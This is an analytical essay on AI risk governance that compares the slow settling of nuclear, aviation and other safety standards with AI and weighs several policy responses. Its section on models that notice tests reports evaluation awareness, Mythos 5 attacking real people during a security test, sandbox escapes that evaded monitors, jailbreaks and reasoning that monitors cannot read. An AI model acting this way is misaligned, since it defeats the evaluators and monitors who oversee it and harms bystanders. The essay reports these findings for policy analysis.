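AI developers don't have to invent risk assessment from scratch, because fault trees, controlled trials and confidential near-miss reports already exist. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works on lessons for AI from nuclear history and found the ones on domestic safety regulation fairly optimistic. Several of these recommend that AI developers set acceptable levels of risk in advance, as nuclear regulators do.

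AI developers have begun to borrow some methods from other industries. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks down the risk that the company's models will act against people's intentions into eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. British nuclear operators have long argued for the safety of their plants in a similar form, called a safety case. But engineers can put measured failure rates for pumps and valves into a safety case, whereas Anthropic's report expresses likelihood in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

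Governments also have testers in place. By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had led two years of tests on leading models, according to the factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025). In 2026 AISI announced agreements on safety research with Germany and with Australia's equivalent institute. The AEC had no foreign counterparts to work with when it set up Teller's committee, but it could refuse a licence. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not trying to impose requirements, but hopes to help companies develop good practice that could later inform formal standards.

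AI can do some of the research too. Developers already use one model to monitor another, and Anthropic's risk report includes a review of its argument by Claude, the company's model. It is less clear how much AI can help. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, which has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. AI can therefore probably do more to speed up the search for flaws in a safeguard, which people can confirm by testing them, than the choice of which harms to count.

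Faster research would also shorten only part of the delay. Officials spent 18 years developing a method for assessing severe nuclear accidents and another 20 accepting it and putting it into practice. If AI had cut the first period to two years and left the second unchanged, the process would still have taken 22 years. Faster research would not overcome the resistance and lack of authority behind most of the avoidable delays.

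### What a billion users can show

More than a billion people use AI. Suppose each has one conversation a day, and one conversation in a million causes a certain harm. That harm would then occur about 1,000 times a day, and a company that looked for it would soon find it.

Three million conversations without a particular harm would be reasonable evidence, by the rule of three, that its rate is below one in a million. A billion conversations a day would supply that many in a little over four minutes, whereas aircraft makers have no comparable source of data.

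A conversation counts as evidence only if somebody would have noticed any harm. Staff who read 1,000 conversations a day would need more than eight years to read three million. Automated monitors are much faster but miss some harms, and a monitor that catches half of them needs six million conversations to support the same conclusion. Some harms appear long after the conversation ends, for instance when someone follows bad medical advice for months. Developers can still measure frequent, visible harms faster than any earlier industry could, so agreement on those could come quickly.

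None of this helps with a first catastrophe. A year at the same rate of use contains 365 billion conversations. If none of them causes a catastrophe, the highest rate compatible with that record is 3 in 365 billion per conversation. The next year would contain another 365 billion, so the number of catastrophes to expect in it could be as high as:

(3 ÷ 365 billion) × 365 billion = 3

Wider use of AI doesn't shorten the time needed to show that catastrophes are rare. More conversations without a catastrophe lower the upper limit on the risk per conversation, but they also create more chances for a catastrophe each year. Showing that catastrophes happen less than once a century would take 300 years of AI use without one. A shorter period without a catastrophe can't rule out a higher rate, but that doesn't mean catastrophes are likely.

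Even 300 years would help only if the technology stayed the same. A model that knows too little to help design a weapon will have a perfect record on weapons however many people use it, but that record is no evidence of how a more capable successor would behave. The conversations are also not independent, because all copies of a model share the same flaws. If every copy would misbehave in a situation that has not yet arisen, even a billion conversations would not have tested for it.

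### Scope, change and attackers

Reactor safety officials had one main harm to prevent, the release of radioactive material, though it could happen in many ways. The experts in the Delphi study had to consider 24 AI risks, and someone who understands weapons may know little about elections or jobs. AI companies could still agree on how to manage cyberattacks before they agree on the other risks, as the biologists at Asilomar did with laboratory accidents. Like the Asilomar agreement, theirs would leave out some serious dangers.

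The speed of change is harder to overcome. Rasmussen's team spent three years on the Reactor Safety Study, and the plants it had analysed were still running when it finished. Anthropic was testing Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026 and had moved on to Mythos 5.2 by November. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable results. By the time a three-year study of any of these models was finished, Anthropic would have replaced the model several times. AI developers also lack the slow design change that, in Downer's view, helped make airliners reliable.

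The measures of AI risk have been changing along with the models. Anthropic's August report lists thresholds the company had adopted since its previous risk report for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Companies should revise their thresholds as they learn more, but other companies and regulators can't easily adopt a threshold that may change before they have finished studying it.

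Attackers add to the difficulty, because they look for whatever the safeguards miss. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks and expect the figure to hold next year, but a failure rate for an AI safeguard holds only until somebody finds a way round it and tells others. The British government's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting past a model's safety rules. According to the official announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Several hours of work would still not stop a determined criminal, and the testers could get round the safeguards of every system they tried.

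None of the eleven agreements in the earlier comparison had to withstand people trying to cause the harm they were meant to prevent. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how long agreement on AI misuse will take, and probably underestimates it.

### Models that notice tests

An AI model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two, whereas a boiler behaves the same way in an inspector's pressure test as it would at that pressure on the river. On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people catch a misbehaving model were weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some had weakened faster than AISI expected.

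In one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it or behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring those effects, by looking inside the model for signs that it regarded the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached the company's cut-off for this in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post argues that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for that change.

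A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's own security tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not involved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model that suspects it is being tested may therefore behave better than usual if it is right and worse than usual if it is wrong. The investigators recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought it was in a simulation.

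AISI also measured how well monitors catch a model that tries to leave its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits its actions. The monitor had access to the model's actions but not its written reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI had switched off the model's normal safeguards for the test. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

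Reading a model's reasoning helps less if the model can solve hard problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. The previous best model could do this only for problems that would take the student about six minutes.

These results bear directly on the second milestone. Companies and officials can agree to run the same test, but that agreement is of little use if they cannot tell whether a good result reflects the model or the test. Nuclear officials spent years arguing over incomplete data, but they did not have to worry that pumps and valves would behave differently when tested.

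### Time needed and time available

AI's abilities have risen quickly while these arguments continued. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. That is still less than half of the projects, but more than 16 times the best score 13 months earlier.

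Forecasts of AI progress differ widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said the second was at least most of a decade away, but AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check changed his mind over about three months. In a later discussion, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he conceded that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. METR thought that Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

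In late November Patel hosted a debate between two researchers, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gave a chance of around 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo more than 50 per cent, that before 2029 AI would start improving itself so fast that it became more competent than any human expert (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Another researcher, Paul Christiano, gave a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nobody slowed down, there could be AI powerful enough to overthrow the government (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

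All four forecasts come from one podcast host and his guests, so they don't represent researchers in general. The 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median forecast was 2047, came before most of the recent progress.

The next table applies the pace of earlier agreements to AI. The first three rows start from December 2026, assuming serious negotiations begin then. The other rows start from the first sales in 2020.

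| Precedent | Time it took | AI would finish by |
|---|---|---|
| Formal talks on limits in the ozone treaty | 9 months | September 2027 |
| Recombinant DNA, from public letter to guidelines | 23 months | November 2028 |
| Drafting the boiler code | Under 4 years | Late 2030 |
| Credible nuclear accidents | 14 years | 2034 |
| Complex aircraft systems | 17 years | 2037 |
| Median of the eleven cases | 45 years | 2065 |

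At the median pace, agreement would come too late on all of these forecasts, including the 2023 survey's. The nuclear and aviation paces would be fast enough for Erdil's median date but not for Patel's. The only precedents fast enough for agreement before 2029 are the ozone talks and the recombinant DNA guidelines, and both had advantages that AI lacks. The ozone talks followed years of research and had to deal with only a few large producers, while the recombinant DNA guidelines were backed by control of the research money.

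Erdil is the most cautious of the forecasters in that debate, and his figure still implies a one-in-five chance that the deadline is about two years away. Late agreement would also matter more for AI than it did for boilers. Congress could still act on steamboats after 45 years because no single explosion threatened the country, whereas a loss of control over AI might leave no one able to learn from it.

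### Does slow adoption buy time?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor think such deadlines rest on a mistaken view of how technology changes the world. They argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay from April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades.

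Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages of technological change: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms decide to use those products, and society reorganises around them. The first stage can be fast without speeding up the last. Factory owners gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until they rearranged their factories around production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes have serious consequences. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Because Narayanan and Kapoor think most harm comes from using AI rather than developing it, they conclude that slow adoption gives people time to adapt.

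The latest versions of this argument keep its core claim. In the July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) estimated that removing the barriers to AI's economic effects might take a couple of decades. He reported that agents' accuracy had risen sharply over about 24 months, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds on the same 70 per cent of tasks every time is useful for those tasks, but one that fails unpredictably 30 per cent of the time on any task is not, even though both score 70 per cent on a typical benchmark. In November, Kapoor and colleagues again argued that human and organisational change would limit the pace more than AI's abilities would.

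Surveys from 2026 mostly fit this account. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, most firms have not reorganised around AI. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* show that a quarter of American businesses use AI, though more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* found that 53 per cent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37 per cent.

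But averages across the economy are a poor guide to the dangers on Karnofsky's list. One criminal could use AI to build a weapon even if 84 per cent of employees don't use it every day. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, so they did not depend on customers using the models. AISI wrote in October that risks were now emerging earlier, during development, which contradicts the assumption that most harm comes later. Adoption data is a better guide to how long people have to prepare for changes in medicine, law or employment.

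Adoption has also been fastest in the work that produces AI. In a post in September, Narayanan wrote that AI had come to write nearly all the code at many companies within about a year, but that companies were releasing software only moderately faster because people still had to decide what to build and check the results. He considers this human bottleneck essential for keeping control, and accepts that this could change if AI developed its successors without people in the process. He makes the same exception in his lecture. His argument applies only if the event Patel predicts does not occur, so it doesn't refute Patel's forecast.

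Extra time also helps only if people use it to prepare. The 2025 essay lists American steamboats among the industries in which competition once undermined safety, and argues that such races end when regulation makes companies bear the costs of their accidents. That broadly happened with steamboats, but not until 1852. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan was hopeful about catastrophic risks and summed up the world's preparations as "We have work to do but we're on track". But the steamboat example shows that an industry can have decades to prepare and leave most of that time unused.

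### What an analogy can support

The argument so far relies on comparing AI with very different technologies. Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is software, which is hard to detect and easy to copy, and that it is developed mainly by private companies and used throughout the economy. They also argue that governments agreed about nuclear danger after Hiroshima but do not agree about the danger of AI, although Röhrlich's account suggests that the earlier agreement was weaker than people remember.

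Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match. Researchers have borrowed terms from nuclear history, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry between states. That history has also made ambitious ideas respectable, because governments seriously discussed international control of atomic energy in the 1940s. Toby Ord, one of the researchers in the review, found that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb. He concluded that an AI company could not rely on secrecy to stay far ahead of its rivals, and so should not leave safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system. This warning applies even if AI and nuclear weapons are alike only in that valuable secrets leak.

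Hatz counts it as a valuable lesson when researchers discover that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. But if both matches and mismatches count in the nuclear analogy's favour, nothing could count against it. Researchers also usually discover the mismatch by studying AI, and might have reached the same conclusion without the nuclear case. Hatz included only works that draw recommendations for AI from nuclear history, which may also make the analogy look more useful than it is. People who found nothing useful in that history were unlikely to write such a work.

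Still, the distinction between copying a policy and learning from a case helps with the question of speed. The median industry took 45 years, but that would predict AI's pace only if AI resembled those industries in most of the ways that affected theirs, and it doesn't. It takes much less similarity to learn that companies resist rules that cost them money, or that a method can exist for 20 years before officials rely on it. Hatz cautions that, even for these lessons, the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it. As AI has developed, the literature has already moved from comparing it with the discovery of fission to comparing it with later treaties and regulation.

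## What to do while agreement is missing

Companies and governments have to decide now how to handle AI, however long agreement takes. They can choose from four main kinds of advice. Karnofsky wants companies to publish rough policies and keep revising them. Researchers at SaferAI, a group that assesses AI companies' risk management, want companies to copy the methods of aviation and nuclear power. A third group would delay detailed rules until the knowledge behind them is more settled, and a fourth would stop development until someone can show that the danger is small enough.

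### Publish early and revise often

Technology companies release limited products before they fully understand them, see what goes wrong and improve them. Karnofsky wants them to develop safety frameworks in the same way. The first frameworks were openly rough. Google DeepMind called its own exploratory, and OpenAI labelled its first version "Beta". In Karnofsky's view, the realistic alternative to rough frameworks was almost no risk management until the science matured, rather than rigorous commitments. He therefore suggested that critics worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them.

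Companies have made enough revisions to pass one part of that test. Karnofsky complained in December 2024 that there had been few. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in its change log, from September 2023 to July 2026. Google DeepMind published four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. OpenAI replaced its December 2023 framework in April 2025. Together, these three companies made at least 12 revisions, 11 of them after Karnofsky's article.

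The direction of the changes is less encouraging. These are the main ones:

| Revision | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Retesting after six months of improvements instead of three |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Separate reports on whether safeguards work | May release a "critical risk" model if a rival already has |
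| Anthropic, May 2025 | – | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular reports on overall risk | No commitment to pause |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Tracks some risks earlier and raises security against misuse | – |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Must disclose when it redacts a public report | Fewer staff may see the full report |

Companies mostly became stricter about what they report and looser about what could force them to delay a model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". DeepMind, by contrast, tightened its framework in April 2026 by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

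Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers in the same month it first had to apply the standard. It argued that the main danger was many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick for bypassing the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company made the change because it had learned something or to avoid a burden.

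Anthropic's change log omits two other changes. The first version of the policy let the company loosen its safeguards in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version let it do so whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also dropped a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that several companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. They warn that outsiders cannot easily distinguish learning from backsliding unless companies record and explain every change.

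Critics object that a promise means very little if the company can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep. Until February 2026, Anthropic said it would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It then dropped that commitment in a revision that Karnofsky led. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists this among many commitments that the company abandoned. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

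Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. The old policy also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have meant stopping work. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began publishing reports that explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, including the risks of some models it uses only internally. But the company still largely evaluates itself, and Williams and Freund worry that others will copy the weaker commitments without the fuller reports.

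Their reply defends honesty well, but it does not show that repeated revision makes AI safer. A company could pass Karnofsky's frequency test by loosening its policy every three months. The test would work better if it also counted revisions that would have stopped or delayed a model the previous version allowed.

The ozone treaty is the best precedent for starting with weak commitments. Its first limits were too weak, but members had agreed to review them, and governments, rather than CFC makers, tightened them after three years. The steamboat act of 1838 is less encouraging. Congress started with a rough rule, left owners to pay their own inspectors, and took 14 years to replace the rule.

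### Copy the methods of older industries

SaferAI's researchers think AI companies are reinventing risk management, and doing it badly. In Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, they set out how a company could get from an acceptable level of risk to a decision about a particular model:

1. Set a risk tolerance, their term for an acceptance criterion. One example is a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.
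2. Describe step by step how the harm could happen, and have experts estimate the probability of each step.
3. Choose a key risk indicator, which is something measurable that stands in for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks.
4. Choose a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work, and decide what level they must reach once the model passes a given score.
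5. Stop development if the safeguards can't reach that level.

In one invented example, a model that scores 60 per cent on a hacking test called Cybench must have a specified level of protection against theft, to keep the chance of around $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent a year. The tolerable risk and the quality of a company's safeguards together determine how capable its model may be. Companies that set capability thresholds without a risk tolerance therefore leave out the figure needed to justify those thresholds.

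Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance, as the FAA does for aircraft, and companies should publish their own until regulators do. They also want companies to do most of the risk management work before the final training run, before a release date puts pressure on the people doing it.

Malcolm Murray, who helped write both SaferAI papers, recommends learning from a wider range of industries in AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025). AI risk changes quickly, as it does in financial markets, and often involves an adversary, as in cybersecurity. It also takes many forms, like the risks a large company faces, and, like pollution, it falls on people outside the company that creates it. He thinks industries that change slowly, such as nuclear power, are probably the wrong place to look for methods. However, the framework he co-wrote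 takes its method of modelling accidents from nuclear power and aviation.

Borrowed calculations can make guesses look like measurements. Suppose a cyberattack requires four independent steps, and experts give each a 30 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that all four succeed is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.81 per cent

That is below a limit of 1 per cent, so the model passes. If the true figure for each step is 40 per cent, the chance is 2.56 per cent and the model should have failed, while at 20 per cent the chance is 0.16 per cent. The result changes sixteenfold, but few experts could reliably tell 20 per cent from 40 per cent for an attack that nobody has carried out. Campos and colleagues concede that present methods cannot rigorously show that safeguards keep risk below a chosen limit.

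Three researchers writing for MIRI favour a much more drastic policy, but they reply that sound engineering requires people to put a number on their uncertainty, even when the number is a guess, and to update it as they learn. In the example, an honest company would report a range from 0.16 to 2.56 per cent. Because part of that range is above the limit, the company could not claim to have met the limit. It would have to improve its safeguards or find out more about the four steps. Outsiders could dispute a particular estimate instead of arguing about whether the model seemed safe.

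British aviation officials set a numerical target for automatic landings, which gave engineers something to design for before any passenger depended on the equipment. But those engineers could measure how often parts failed, and they did not have to guard against parts deliberately evading the safety rules. The Reactor Safety Study is a closer parallel to AI. Its overconfident summary damaged trust in the method for years, but its finding about small leaks was useful even though the absolute figures were doubtful. AI companies would probably do better to use early calculations to find their weakest safeguard than to announce that a model is safe.

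Much of what older industries do involves no such calculation. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks on 65 criteria, based mainly on the paper by Campos and colleagues. Anthropic came top with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. For comparison, they worked out the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion:

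| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practice of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest for governance, where other industries already have arrangements that AI companies could copy. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and none promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. A company could fix both without any advance in the science of AI risk.

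Several of the people who wrote the criteria also did the scoring, so a low score partly reflects a company's disagreement with SaferAI about what a framework should contain. The scores also cover written commitments rather than what companies do, and they predate Anthropic's February 2026 revision.

### Hold back detailed rules

Some methods may be too immature to copy into a standard. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using bias in language models as their test case. They chose it as a complex but relatively mature area of AI policy that the latest systems had complicated further.

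Bias is easier to measure in simpler systems. Suppose an employer uses software to select job applicants, and it picks 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's. Under an American rule of thumb, anything below 80 per cent may indicate discrimination, so an inspector can compare the software's results with that threshold. A language model that writes stories or gives career advice produces no such rate. Its bias is also harder to measure because other companies build it into products for many different purposes and its makers keep updating it. Even the 80 per cent rule may not suit other countries, since one interviewee said that a system following it would be illegal in Britain.

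ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to write. Anthropic revised its safety policy eight times in under 21 months, so a detailed standard based on the policy's first version could have been out of date before publication. Roberts and Ziosi therefore want established standards bodies to concentrate on "trailing-edge" matters, such as shared definitions and procedures for managing risk. Faster organisations, including government AI institutes and industry consortia, would write the "leading-edge" specifications, such as how to test a new model for a dangerous ability.

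This could leave the most dangerous questions to organisations that nobody has to obey. Roberts and Ziosi recognise the problem in their discussion of the internet, where a newer and quicker group took over from ISO. Companies followed its standards because their products would not otherwise connect. AI safety standards mostly protect other people, so companies have less reason to follow them without outside pressure. Industry could also have too much influence. One interviewee said that well-paid technology company staff spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five.

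They propose connecting the two kinds of organisation. A slowly written standard can require a company to test its models, while a faster body keeps the test up to date. A regulator can then enforce the duty to test without rewriting the law for every new model. Congress did something similar in 1962, when it required proof that drugs worked and left the FDA to define an adequate study.

A stronger version of the same view would postpone binding rules as well as technical detail. Karnofsky doesn't share it, but he explains its main appeal. A company can revise its own policy at any time, but every change to a law means a new political fight, and a new agency is hard to abolish. If legislators misjudge the risk, the mistake could last for years.

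President Trump is the most powerful opponent of strict rules. In November 2026 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Earlier that month he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. His stated concern is competition rather than immature science, so better knowledge of the risks might not change his position.

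The first American rules on recombinant DNA are a case for waiting, because they soon needed revising and the NIH was slow to relax them. Leaded petrol is the strongest case against waiting. While officials waited after 1926, the question of its safety stayed unresolved because the companies that paid for most of the studies did not want to resolve it.

People who favour delay could answer that governments should collect evidence in the meantime. Karnofsky suggests three ways to do that or to prepare for later rules. Legislators could require companies to publish their practices and submit to audits, but let the companies decide the details. They could set up expert institutes with staff and money but few powers. They could also give courts general guidance on lawsuits over AI harms and let judges decide each case. A delay with these measures would be much easier to defend than the one after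 1926, although companies would already be under some binding rules.

### Stop until the danger is small enough

Three MIRI researchers, Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer, writing for themselves rather than the institute, think none of this is enough. They think a framework must estimate the total risk a company imposes on society, and the company must halt when that risk exceeds the expected benefits. They believe that if anyone with today's understanding built an AI far more capable than people, the most likely outcome would be disaster.

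Their criticism of company frameworks is that they cover only the dangers somebody has already thought of. They compare this with crossing a minefield while avoiding only the mines that a detector can find. A mature industry assumes that it has missed something and allows for it. To see why this matters, suppose a new model has a dangerous ability. There is a 5 per cent chance that the company never thought to look for it, a 5 per cent chance that its test misses it, and a 10 per cent chance that the safeguards fail. The chance that at least one of these things goes wrong is:

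1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 19 per cent

Each figure might look tolerable in a separate report, but together they mean there is nearly a one-in-five chance that nothing controls the ability. None of the company frameworks that the three researchers examined includes a process for combining such figures.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not passed. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that its definitions would cover existing systems.

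Anthropic's argument against pausing alone applies only partly to such a law, which would bind every American developer at once but not developers in other countries. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, describes AI companies as hostages of one another, and a shared legal duty is one way to address this. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

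A harder objection is that the halt might never end. If Karnofsky is right that good evidence may not be available until the dangerous systems exist, a ban on building them would also prevent the research that could justify lifting the ban. Nuclear power could not have met a demand to prove its safety from experience, since almost seventy years of operation have not shown whether the world's reactors meet the American target for core damage.

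The MIRI researchers can reply that they don't demand certainty. They ask companies to publish their estimates of risk and benefit and to stop if the risk is greater, which a company could do with rough figures. The halt could then end once the estimated risk no longer exceeded the benefit, but people would still have to decide how much benefit could justify a small chance of human extinction. The researchers expect that honest estimates would put the risk far too high to continue, so in practice they are proposing a long halt.

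The pause in recombinant DNA research that began in 1974 is the best evidence that a halt can work, since federal guidelines followed within two years. But scientists had stopped only a small part of their work, and the main American funder could enforce their agreement. The Sanders and Casar bill is much broader than that pause. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be closer to the 1974 pause.

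Even a narrow ban needs a workable definition. Anthropic changed its own threshold for automated AI research three times between February and July 2026. Under the latest version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Biologists in 1974 could tell whether they were putting DNA from an animal virus into bacteria, but an AI company might not know it had crossed the threshold until later.

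The Hanford reactors are the most discouraging precedent for a halt. Officials wanted plutonium for nuclear weapons, so they kept the reactors running despite warnings from Teller's committee. Trump's condition that guardrails must not leave the United States far behind China suggests that a government that sees itself in a race would make the same choice about AI.
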